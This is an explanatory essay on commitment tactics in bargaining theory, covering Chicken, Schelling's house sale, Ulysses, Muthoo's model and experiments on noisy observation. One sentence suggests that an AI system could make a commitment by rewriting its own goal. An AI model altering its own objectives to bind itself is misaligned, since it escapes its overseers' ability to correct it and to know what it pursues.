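# Commitment in Bargaining: How Binding Itself Changes What an Agent Pursues

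## What does it mean to change what an agent pursues but not what it values?

In the study of bargaining and conflict, an agent makes a commitment when it removes some of its later options, or changes its later incentives, to influence what someone else does. In two examples from Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior*, a trade union builds up a strike fund before wage talks, and a negotiator announces a minimum demand in public, so that giving way would damage the negotiator's reputation. The agent could also be a state, a firm or a computer program. Economists have studied commitments closely since Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which treated the power to bind oneself as a source of bargaining strength.

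After binding itself, the agent behaves as though it wanted something else. A negotiator who has publicly set a minimum walks away from an offer just below it, as though no deal were better than a slightly disappointing one. The people the negotiator represents would still have been better off with that deal.

A commitment can change an agent's *effective objective* without changing its *underlying values*. Its underlying values are what it ultimately cares about, and it judges outcomes by them both before and after any commitment. Its effective objective is the objective that would explain its choices once its commitments are in place. The two are the same for an agent that has made no commitments and does not suffer from weakness of will.

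### A game of Chicken

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It represents an agent's values with a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. The numbers also describe how the agent handles risk, because it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so a utility of −9 means nothing by itself, but the gaps between utilities can be compared. In the game below, falling from 1 to −9 is five times as bad as falling from 5 to 3.

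In one version of the game Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must choose to Dare (drive on) or Swerve without first seeing what the other does. The first number in each cell is player 1's utility.

| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In Chicken, the best response to Swerve is Dare (5 rather than 3), and the best response to Dare is Swerve (1 rather than −9). A *dominated* action does worse than some other action whatever the other player does. Chicken has no dominated actions, since each action is the best response to one of the other player's actions.

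A *Nash equilibrium* is a prediction of every player's strategy in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for focusing on equilibria: if all the players believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would want to depart from it. Chicken has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In each, one player Dares and the other Swerves. Both players Swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by Daring instead.

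The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise between Daring and Swerving. Suppose player 2 Dares with probability *p*. Daring then gives player 1 an average of −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 14*p*, and Swerving gives *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/6. By symmetry, player 1 also Dares with probability 1/6. On average, they collide once in 36 games and each gets about 2.67 per game.

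The payoffs don't determine which of the three equilibria will occur. Myerson analyses a game similar to Chicken, in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99 and each loses 1 if they fight. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims the asset 99 percent of the time, and the expected losses from fighting cancel out the expected gains from the asset. Custom or a respected arbitrator can prevent this by directing both players to one of the other equilibria. A player can also do this by making a commitment, and that player gets to choose the equilibrium.

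The game of Chicken is a crude model of a negotiation in which each side can insist or give way. The collision stands for the *disagreement outcome*, which is what each side gets if they make no deal, such as a house staying unsold or a strike going ahead.

Player 1 would like player 2 to believe that it will Dare no matter what, but saying so is not enough. If player 2 Dared anyway, player 1 would do better to Swerve, and player 2 can work that out. A threat or promise is *credible* when the other side believes it because the agent will have reason to follow through, or no choice but to. Elster gives an example of a threat that is not credible, involving two generals at a border. If the first stays home, each gets 3. If the first invades, the second can fight, which leaves each with 1, or concede some territory, which gives the invader 4 and the defender 2. The defender may threaten to fight,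 but after an invasion it does better to concede, so the first general invades. Myerson observes that when a threat is useful only for influencing the other side's decision, there is no general reason to expect the agent to want to carry it out after that decision.

### Three routes to the 5

Suppose now that player 1, and only player 1, can do something before the game starts, and that player 2 sees it.

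Player 1 can remove an option by locking the steering wheel, so that it can no longer Swerve. Player 2 then gets 1 if it Swerves and −9 if it doesn't, so it Swerves, and Player 1 gets 5.

*Accepting a penalty.* Player 1 keeps the wheel but arranges to lose 11 units of utility if it Swerves, say by lodging a bond with a third party. Its own payoffs become:

| Player 1's utility, penalty included | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
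|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9 | 5 |
| **Swerve** | −10 | −8 |

Dare now dominates Swerve for player 1. Player 2 sees this and Swerves, so player 1 gets 5 and recovers its full bond. Player 1 never pays the penalty, but its size matters. If player 2 Dares, Swerving was originally better for player 1 by 10, so only a penalty above 10 makes Daring better. With a penalty of 8, the game would still be Chicken, and in the equilibrium where player 1 Swerves, it would pay the penalty and end with −7 instead of 1.

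Player 1 stays at home and sends a driver who considers Swerving a disgrace worse than any collision, so the driver prefers to Dare. Player 2 Swerves, and player 1 gets the 5 without sharing the driver's feelings about disgrace. Economists have built a family of models on this kind of delegation. An AI system might in principle do the same without a driver by rewriting its own goal.

An observer who saw only the driving could not tell the three cases apart. In each, the car Dares, and would Dare even if player 2 Dared too. The simplest explanation is that the agent prefers a collision to backing down, and that preference is its effective objective. But the effective objective is a poor measure of how well player 1 has done. If player 2 fails to notice the locked wheel and Dares, player 1 gets −9 and has good reason to wish it had been able to Swerve, whereas the hired driver might be content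 with the same wreck.

Verbeek (2007) attributes to Elster the view that an agent prefers one thing to another if and only if it chooses the first when offered both. Even on this view, what an agent pursues can change without a change in what it values, because a commitment changes the options or who chooses among them. With the wheel locked, Player 1 never gets to choose between collision and retreat. With the bond, it chooses between a collision and a retreat that costs 11, which is a different pair of options. If it were offered the original pair again, it would choose as it did before.

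In Chicken, player 1's underlying values and effective objective favour different actions only if player 2 Dares, which is the event the commitment was meant to prevent. If player 2 Swerves, Daring is best by the underlying values too, 5 against 3, and player 1 would not use a spare key to the steering lock if it had one. This is a feature of threats, and promises work the other way round. As Elster points out, a threat that works need not be carried out, whereas a promise of reward has to be honoured, so the promiser has to give something up when the promise succeeds.

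### Ulysses and the later self

The best-known story about self-binding, which involves no bargaining, is in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast to keep him from going to them. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) uses as its epigraph the lines in which Ulysses orders the crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The paper is about saving and spending, and it explains why someone might need to bind themselves even without an outside temptation like the Sirens' song.

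Strotz imagines a person planning how to spread consumption over time. The plan maximises a sum of momentary utilities, each multiplied by a weight λ that depends on how far away the moment is. When the person reviews the plan later, the remaining moments are all closer, so their weights have changed and the old plan is generally no longer the best one. Strotz proved that the person will stick to it in all circumstances only if λ(*t*) = *kᵗ*, which means that each further unit of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Anyone who discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future will keep making plans and abandoning them, even without new information or an unexpected change of taste.

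An example from Elster shows how. Suppose a reward *t* periods away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value, and a person must choose between a reward of 3 and a reward of 10 that comes three periods later. Three periods before the smaller reward arrives, the two are worth 0.75 and about 1.43, so the person intends to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward arrives, it is worth 3 and the larger one only 2.5, so the person takes the smaller one. A fine of 0.6 for taking it, set in advance and payable immediately, would lower its value to 2.4. The person would then wait as originally intended, so the fine, like player 1's bond, would never be paid.

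The devices are much the same as in bargaining. Elster's list for resisting temptation begins with removing the tempting option and attaching a penalty to it. At an addiction centre in Denver, doctors who used cocaine could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use and asking it to revoke their licences. The centre would send the letter if they tested positive. Coleridge had a counterpart to the hired driver. He paid a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force, and when he later wanted opium, he threatened to sue the man for assault.

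The two commitments differ in purpose. Player 1's bond works by influencing what player 2 believes, so it is useless if player 2 has never heard of it, whereas the fine on the early reward would work in complete secrecy. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) calls the first kind strategic precommitment and the second non-strategic. A precommitment is a commitment made before the bargaining or temptation it is meant to govern. Elster considers the non-strategic kind a second-best remedy for an agent who expects to act irrationally, while the strategic kind can be fully rational.

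The act alone often does not show which kind it is. A commander who burns the bridges behind an army may want to show the enemy that the army cannot retreat, or may fear that the soldiers (or the commander) will run. Elster thinks one has to find out what the agent intended, since the agent may not have been aiming at the benefit that followed. Either kind can involve emotions. People bind themselves against anger, and, as Elster (2000) observes in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, they also bind themselves to anger to get their way.

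Player 1 also differs from Ulysses in having one set of values throughout, so there is no question of which player 1 to consult. Ulysses wants one thing on the open sea and another within earshot of the Sirens. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates are supposed to know which Ulysses to trust. Strotz was pessimistic about such questions, and thought that a person over time is really a series of persons whose interests are as hard to compare as those of strangers. *Binding the Self* (2023), published in *Ethics*, gives a more definite answer. It holds that a person has the authority to arrange such a restraint only insofar as the earlier instruction is a better expression than the later plea of the values still attributable to that person at the time of the plea. If that is right, the ropes keep Ulysses's conduct in line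 with his values when his desires would pull it away. Player 1's lock, by contrast, gains its advantage by ensuring that, in one situation, player 1 would act against its values.

### Persuasion, bluffing and changes of mind

Player 1 could also get player 2 to Swerve by persuading it that a collision at this speed would be fatal. This would change player 2's beliefs about the world, perhaps justifiably, but not player 1's own options or incentives.

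Player 1 could also bluff by pretending that the wheel is locked. If player 2 believes this, the result is the same as with a real lock. If player 2 Dares anyway, a bluffer can still Swerve and get a payoff of 1, whereas a committed player would collide. The bluffer pretends to have a new effective objective without acquiring one. Elster repeats a report that President Nixon, with Henry Kissinger's encouragement, cultivated an erratic style so that the Soviets would think he might act against American interests if they provoked him. If Nixon was only pretending, this was a bluff of the same kind. The distinction between bluffing and commitment isn't always clear, though, because an agent that would lose a valuable reputation by backing down has a real reason not to.

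A real change of mind alters an agent's values, and therefore the standard for judging the result. If player 1 came to think that backing down was worse than a collision, a collision would no longer be a commitment gone wrong. Economists tend to be wary of explanations that rely on such changes. Myerson remarks that a theory in which preferences can be reshaped at will could "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it. According to Shefrin (2025), when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people *appear* to change their minds over time, for instance by putting off today what they put off yesterday.

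It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent's values have changed or only its behaviour. Strotz supposed that some people who learn to be thrifty are trained so thoroughly that their tastes change, and they come to discount the future at a constant rate. Others keep their impatient tastes but learn to plan as if they did not have them. Both groups save steadily most of the time, but the second group occasionally binges. They will also accept a savings account that prevents early withdrawals, which the first group does not need.

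## How can a bargainer gain by giving up options?

In Chicken, the payoffs don't determine which driver will give way. Schelling found that they don't determine the price in ordinary haggling either. In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. Suppose also that the seller would take $14,000 rather than keep it. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, by $6,000 in total, and the price they agree on determines how they split that gain.

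Even if both know these figures, they cannot work out a single price from them. Say the buyer insists on $16,000. The seller knows that he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house, so she has no reason to take his insistence seriously. If she insists on $17,000, he has no reason to take her seriously either, because he knows she would accept less rather than lose the sale. At every price in the range, at least one of them would have retreated further if pressed, and the other knows it. "There is no resting place," Schelling writes. On his account, whoever eventually concedes does so because they expect the other not to.

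A bargainer who visibly cannot retreat gets the price they named. Schelling thought that being richer, cleverer or tougher than the other side often weakens a bargainer, although people usually expect it to help. For example, a government that can't collect its own taxes may receive foreign aid that donors would refuse to a more capable one.

### The house and the bet

The buyer wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Schelling advises making this true, since a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him. The seller would be convinced, but the buyer would gain nothing, because he would be paying $16,000 for a house worth $16,000 to him.

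An enforceable bet with a third party works better. The buyer bets that he will pay no more than $16,000, agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, and then shows the seller the contract. The table gives his gain from buying at various prices, both with this forfeit and with a smaller one.

| Price | Buyer's gain, no bet | With a $5,000 forfeit | With a $2,000 forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
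| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 | $0 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | −$1,000 |

Suppose a buyer who values a house at $20,000 has bet $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for it. He will refuse any higher price, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and forfeit $5,000, whereas without a sale he gains and forfeits nothing. The seller can take $16,000, which is $2,000 above her minimum, or keep the house. If they would otherwise have split the difference at $17,000, the bet raises the buyer's gain from $3,000 to $4,000, and he never pays the forfeit.

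The $2,000 forfeit only lowers the buyer's limit to $18,000. A seller who understands this can hold out for a price just under $18,000, and the buyer will pay it, hand over the forfeit and gain almost nothing. Against a seller that stubborn, he would have done no worse without a bet. To bring his limit down to $16,000, the forfeit has to be at least $4,000, the difference between what the house is worth to him and the price he named. The extra $1,000 in Schelling's version gives some protection if the house is worth slightly more to him than $20,000.

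The same reasoning applies to other prices. A buyer who knew that the seller's minimum was $14,000 could name a price just above it, back it with a $6,000 forfeit and take nearly the whole surplus. But if the buyer guessed wrong and the minimum were really $17,000, the bet on $16,000 would rule out every price the seller could accept, and they would lose a sale worth a combined $3,000 to them. Schelling says that all such tactics carry this risk.

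He also remarks that commitments permanently change, for all practical purposes, the "true" reservation prices. The quotation marks matter because "What is the house worth to you?" and "What is the most you would pay?" normally have the same answer, but after the bet the buyer's honest answers are $20,000 and $16,000. The bet left his underlying values alone but changed his effective objective, so $16,000 is now his actual reservation price, whereas an ordinary haggler would only be asserting it.

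### Threats and promises

The buyer's bet is close to an unconditional commitment, which binds an agent to one course of action whatever the other side does. Schelling compares this to moving first in a game where the first move is an advantage. Threats and promises bind an agent to a particular response, and they are needed when moving first would not help.

Schelling shows this with a game between two players, North and East, which he draws as a graph without numbers. The numbers below fit his graph, with North's payoff first.

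| | East Accepts | East Retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **North Stays** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **North Advances** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a commitment, North Advances and East Accepts, so East gets 2. East can't do better with an unconditional commitment. If East binds itself to Accept, North still Advances. If East binds itself to Retaliate in every case, North Stays and they get 1 each. To do better, East has to bind itself to Retaliate if North Advances, while remaining free to Accept if North Stays. North then gets 0 if it Advances and 2 if it Stays, so it Stays, and East gets 4.

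Like the second general in Elster's example, East would rather not carry out its threat, which would hurt both sides. Schelling distinguishes such a threat from a statement that one will fight if attacked, when the speaker would fight anyway. In that case the speaker needs no commitment, because they are only informing the other side of incentives that already exist.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. For example, the owner of a new car can threaten to ram an old one. A threat is too large to deter only if its size makes it hard to believe. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds may not be believed, since ending the aid would hurt both governments. Schelling suggests dividing such a threat into smaller ones, with a small cut in aid for each small misuse. The donor can more plausibly carry out the first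 few cuts, partly because they teach the recipient to expect the rest.

A promise binds the promiser not to take advantage of the other side's cooperation. In one of Schelling's examples, two people agree that each will give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Once one has paid, the other is tempted to keep the money, and fear of this may prevent the agreement. They can solve this by paying in small alternating instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. Where the law enforces promises, people can rely on it instead. Textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and this right is useful because nobody would lend to a company they could not sue.

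Other promises have no such support. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve may want to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner would promise not to inform on him, but they may not find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

The target of a threat must not be able to cancel it, so the threatener has to be bound to someone else, such as an insurer, an electorate or a third party to a bet. A promise binds the promiser to its recipient, who can waive it. Some situations require both a threat and a promise. A kidnapper, for example, has to threaten to kill the hostage if the family refuses to pay and promise to release the hostage if it pays, because the family has no reason to pay if it expects the hostage to be killed either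 way. In Schelling's game of this type, the player who commits must bind itself, in each case, to do the opposite of what it would otherwise choose.

### Ways of becoming unable to retreat

Schelling thought it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way to make commitments of this kind. He imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there could settle the price by saying "$16,000, cross my heart" before the seller said "$19,000, cross my heart". Without such a phrase, bargainers have to rely on devices that are often ambiguous or available to only one side.

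The buyer's bet is a contract with a third party, whom the seller may be able to pay to cancel it. Insurance contracts can also commit people. Schelling suggests, half seriously, that the right of way on a road might go to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against everything. That driver has no incentive to avoid a crash, so the other driver has to yield. The other driver can't copy the tactic because no company will now sell a second policy. Schelling also suggests that a strong country may use a defence treaty with a weak one to commit itself, giving up an embarrassing freedom to stay out of a war.

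A negotiator can also carry instructions that nobody can change in time. Suppose the house buyer represents a company whose directors have authorised up to $16,000 and cannot legally meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, she has nobody to bargain with about a higher price. American trade negotiators are in a similar position when a law fixes their terms and Congress won't reconvene before the talks end. Without such a law, they might concede point after point, because their partners believe the United States would rather concede than let the talks fail.

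Sometimes a bargainer can bind itself only by staking its reputation. A union that bargains with many plants can say that giving way at one would weaken its position at all the others, but the management of a single plant, dealing with a single union, can't make that argument. A bargainer can even stake its reputation with its current opponent, if the two will meet again. Schelling adds that it is easier to commit to a principle than to a number. A union would struggle to convince anyone that it will strike for $2.07½ an hour but not for $2.02¼. But if the $2.07½ follows from a cost-of-living rule, retreating would discredit the rule, and the union can plausibly refuse to do that.

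Negotiators use public opinion in much the same way. A union that wants $2 and expects an offer of $1.60 may tell its members that the firm can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. The negotiators then risk their own jobs by accepting less, and the management faces a strike that the union's leaders could no longer call off. Governments stir up opinion at home before international talks for similar reasons. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, compares a minority government in a strong democracy with an unelected government. The minority government would suffer far more for breaking its word to the public, so it can expect the better deal. An opponent with no public of its own may respond by trying to hold the talks in secret. Schelling cautions that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator stirred up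 the public as a tactic, by instinct or by accident.

Automatic mechanisms can protect people from threats by taking away their ability to comply. A time lock prevents a bank's staff from opening the vault, so a robber has nothing to gain by threatening them. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. Police officers use numbered tickets that they cannot erase, so a driver has nothing to gain by threatening an officer who has already written down the licence number. Losing an option can also help an attacker. A small force of troops with no means of escape will have to fight, and everyone can see that. The economist Arthur Smithies used the term "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of government agencies that spend their annual budget early in the year so that their need for more money becomes irresistible.

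### Anger and other emotions

*Why do people keep their promises?* (del Corral, 2015) reviews reputation and emotion as two ways promises and threats become credible, neither of which needs a lock or contract. Schelling mentioned emotion only in passing. He observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener might also pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage to himself, though Schelling suspected that this option was most available to people who really were vengeful.

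Economists later built a theory of the emotions on this idea. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled tastes as if people had them because they help bind people to actions that will later look unattractive. In one of Frank's examples, blushing when telling a lie is embarrassing, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) also proposed a strategic role for emotions. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace the theory from Schelling to Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), which argued that natural selection shaped passions such as love, jealousy and rage to work as internal commitment devices. A seller who flies into a rage at a low offer may get a better price than a calm one,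 because the buyer can see that she would turn down a profitable sale.

Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment first published as *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which destroys the whole sum. Before making an offer, each proposer received a written demand from the responder for either 50 or 70 percent of the money, along with a short video of the responder's face. The face belonged to a trained actress and was either angry or neutral. Proposers who received the 70 percent demand offered more, on average, when the face was angry. With the 50 percent demand, the face made no difference. This suggests that anger made a doubtful threat more believable. Responders in such games often reject offers of less than half, so a threat to do so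 is credible without an angry face.

The stakes were only a dollar, and because an actress sent the demands, the experiment could not show whether angry people carry out more of their threats. For promises, the evidence is mixed on whether seeing someone smile makes a partner cooperate. Reed and DeScioli filmed people talking before a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. Those who smiled more cooperated more, but seeing the smiles did not reliably make their partners cooperate, though some other experiments have found that it does. *Credible Threats* (2025) combines a model and an experiment in which anger makes spoken threats credible enough to deter people, in settings where standard theory predicts that words would have no effect.

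The distinction between values and objectives is harder to apply to anger than to a bet. The house buyer never stops preferring the house at $17,000 to no house, but a furious seller may, for the moment, really prefer keeping her house to selling it for $16,000. If she regrets the lost sale once she calms down, her underlying values seem to have stayed the same while anger briefly determined her choices. This is harder to say of a lasting disposition such as a conscience. Frank's model concerns tastes of this kind, and a person who has them may have no other values that would make her regret them.

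### When backing down is possible but costly

Many real commitments are less binding than a time lock. A union leader who settles for less than they publicly demanded loses some standing, and probably loses more the further the settlement falls short. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) studied bargaining in which both sides have made partial commitments like this.

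Two bargainers, A and B, are dividing a pie of size 1, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. They announce the shares they want at the same time. They have a deal if the demands add up to no more than the pie. Otherwise, at least one side has to back down and bear a penalty that depends on how far its final share falls below its demand. In that case, the model divides the pie using the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Muthoo showed that, under certain assumptions about the penalties, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which a bargainer's share is larger the more its penalty would grow if it retreated a little further.

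The result is easiest to see when the penalty for backing down is proportional to the size of the retreat. Suppose A demands *a* and B demands *b*. If A receives a share *x* that is less than *a*, it loses *k*_A for each unit of the shortfall, leaving it with *x* − *k*_A(*a* − *x*). B loses *k*_B per unit in the same way. If the demands added up to less than 1, either side could safely ask for more. If they added up to more than 1, at least one side would have to back down and take the penalty, and would have done better to ask for less. So in equilibrium *a* + *b* = 1.

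Now suppose A tries asking for slightly more than *a*. The demands clash, and the Nash solution has to decide who gives way. Moving a small amount δ of the pie from B to A raises A's payoff by (1 + *k*_A)δ, because A gets more pie and also has less of a retreat to pay for. It lowers B's payoff by (1 + *k*_B)δ. The product of the two payoffs goes up if A's proportional gain is larger than B's proportional loss, that is, if

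(1 + *k*_A)/*a* > (1 + *k*_B)/*b*.

In that case A's higher demand succeeds, so the original demands were not an equilibrium. If the inequality runs the other way, A has to retreat and gains nothing by asking for more, but B could then gain by raising its own demand. Neither side is tempted only when the two fractions are equal. Substituting *b* = 1 − *a* gives A's share:

*a* = (1 + *k*_A)/(2 + *k*_A + *k*_B).

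When both sides face the same penalty per unit of retreat, whether high or low, each gets half. If *k*_A = 1 and *k*_B = 0, so that A loses an extra unit for every unit it retreats and B loses nothing extra, A gets 2/3. Demanding more would not help A. If it demanded 0.8, the Nash solution would give it 0.7, but it would lose 0.1 for backing down and end up with 0.6.

In the house sale, the surplus is the $6,000 between the two reservation prices. With *k* = 1 for the buyer and 0 for the seller, the buyer gets $4,000 of it, so the price is $16,000, the same as with the $5,000 bet. Again the buyer pays no penalty, because in equilibrium nobody backs down. Without commitments, the Nash solution would split the surplus evenly and the price would be $17,000.

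The calculation assumes that both sides know both costs, that each side values its share in proportion to the share's size, and that the costs are fixed before the bargaining begins. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, notes that Muthoo's analysis also covers bargainers who dislike risk and costs that rise faster the further a bargainer retreats. The analysis requires costs to be strictly increasing, so the formula covers *k*_B = 0 only as the limit when B's cost shrinks towards zero.

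The most questionable assumption in Muthoo's model is that the Nash solution settles any clash. Dutta replaced it with a second round in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer, and both get nothing if both stick. The model then has many equilibria. With proportional costs, B's share divided by A's can be anything from *k*_B/(1 + *k*_A) to (1 + *k*_B)/*k*_A. If both costs are 1, A can get between a third and two thirds of the pie, whereas Muthoo's model gives exactly half. If both are 10, the range narrows to about 48 to 52 percent. A higher cost of retreat still raises both the most and the least a bargainer can get, so that part of Muthoo's result doesn't depend on the Nash solution, though the exact shares do.

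Dutta's version also explains why a bargainer who would lose a lot by retreating cannot demand everything. The more A demands, the less B would get by accepting and the further B would have to retreat. Past a certain point B would prefer no deal, so B can credibly stand firm and A may have to give way. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2024) later built a fuller theory on this idea, in which the bargainers' demands determine how firmly each can commit.

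## Does a commitment work if the other side cannot see it or can undo it?

The house buyer's bet works only if the seller sees the contract and nobody can cancel it. Schelling insisted on both conditions, and called a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" if the other side does not see and understand it. In practice the other side may have only an unreliable report of the commitment, and the parties to a contract can usually cancel it if they all agree. Economists have worked out how much of the advantage remains in such cases, and it depends largely on whether the agent must act against its own interests even when the commitment succeeds.

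### When the other side might misread the move

Suppose two firms, a leader and a follower, sell the same product. The leader can Expand its output or Hold it steady, and the follower can Shrink its output or Hold. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower Shrinks | Follower Holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader Expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader Holds** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader Holds, because that gives it 1 more than Expanding whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is to Hold too, and each gets 4. The leader can do better if it moves first and the follower sees the move. If the leader Expands, the follower will Shrink, because it gets 2 by Shrinking and 1 by Holding. If the leader Holds, the follower will Hold, because it gets 4 by Holding and 3 by Shrinking. So the leader gets 5 by Expanding and 4 by Holding.

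Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower's view of the leader's move is slightly unreliable. Suppose the follower gets a report that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader will Expand, it will treat any report of "Held" as an error and Shrink anyway. But if the follower will Shrink whatever the report, the leader should Hold and get 6 instead of 5. So the follower can't be certain that the leader will Expand, and the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is the one where both Hold, as if they had moved at the same time. This is true for any chance of error above zero, however small. With no chance of error, the follower would know that a report of "Held" was true and would respond to it.

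The leader has the same problem if the follower can see its move perfectly but has to pay a little to look. A follower that is certain of the move won't pay to check it, which leaves the leader free to Hold. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking reduces the leader's payoff to what it would get if its move were invisible.

Commitment is less fragile in Chicken. Bagwell showed that a game with noisy reports of the first move has the same equilibria, leaving aside randomising, as the game in which both sides move at once. In one of Chicken's equilibria, player 1 Dares and player 2 Swerves. If player 2 is certain that player 1 has locked the wheel, it Swerves whatever the report shows, so Daring is player 1's best response. But the equilibrium in which player 2 Dares and player 1 Swerves also survives, so player 1 can no longer choose between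 them by moving first.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of the two-firm example, the leader Expands 99 percent of the time and Holds 1 percent. Holding occasionally gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the reports. A report of "Held" is equally likely to be a true report of the rare move or a false report of the common one, since each has probability 0.99 × 0.01. After that report, the follower would gain 1 by Shrinking if the leader had Expanded and lose 1 if the leader had Held, so it is indifferent about Shrinking. It Shrinks 49 percent of the time after a report of "Held" and always after a report of "Expanded". The leader then gets about 4.99 from either move, almost as much as with perfect visibility.

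More generally, if reports are wrong with probability ε, where ε is below one quarter, the leader Expands with probability 1 − ε. After a report of "Held", the follower Shrinks with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). With a 10 percent error rate, the leader still gets 4.875 on average.

There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader nearly always Holds and gets little more than 4. Van Damme and Hurkens gave theoretical reasons for expecting the equilibrium that favours the leader. Their solution doesn't always work. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, studied leaders that must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price, and found that no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome with perfect visibility. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium that fully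 preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise signal.

### An experiment with envelopes

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the competing predictions on economics undergraduates in Berlin. The game had the same structure as the one above, with payoffs of up to 6.40 German marks. Each of three sessions had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. In one session, the followers saw the leaders' decisions. In the other two, each leader wrote a decision on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report on the outside. One chip led to a false report in one session, and ten did in the other. The followers chose before opening the envelopes. Another 22 people later played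 ten rounds with the 10 percent error rate.

| Error rate | Leaders who Expanded, first round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

If Bagwell's equilibrium described people's behaviour, leaders would learn to Hold and followers would learn to ignore the reports. With a 10 percent error rate, most leaders did begin by Holding, but they moved towards Expanding with experience. Followers who received a report of "Expanded" chose to Hold in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5 percent), compared with 10.4 percent for followers who had seen the leader Expand for certain. Huck and Müller suspected that leaders in the session without errors sometimes Held out of boredom. In the version published in 2000, they also found no support for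 Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

The leaders' choices fit the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured, but most followers seem to have simply treated the report as fact. In the two sessions with a 10 percent error rate, followers who received a report of "Held" chose to Shrink in 10 of 84 cases, about 12 percent, compared with 37.5 percent in the equilibrium. Against followers who always believe the report, the leader in the example gets 4.8 on average by Expanding and 4.2 by Holding, so moving first is still a considerable advantage. Huck and Müller cautioned that players with more than two moves might end up somewhere between the two predictions.

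The target of a threat can also protect itself by being impossible to reach. Schelling notes that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. He also suggests a "perhaps impractical" law that could immediately confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, leaving the kidnapper nobody to send a ransom demand to. Being unreachable helps only if the threatener knows about it before committing, because afterward he is bound to the threat even if the target never receives it.

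### Secret instructions

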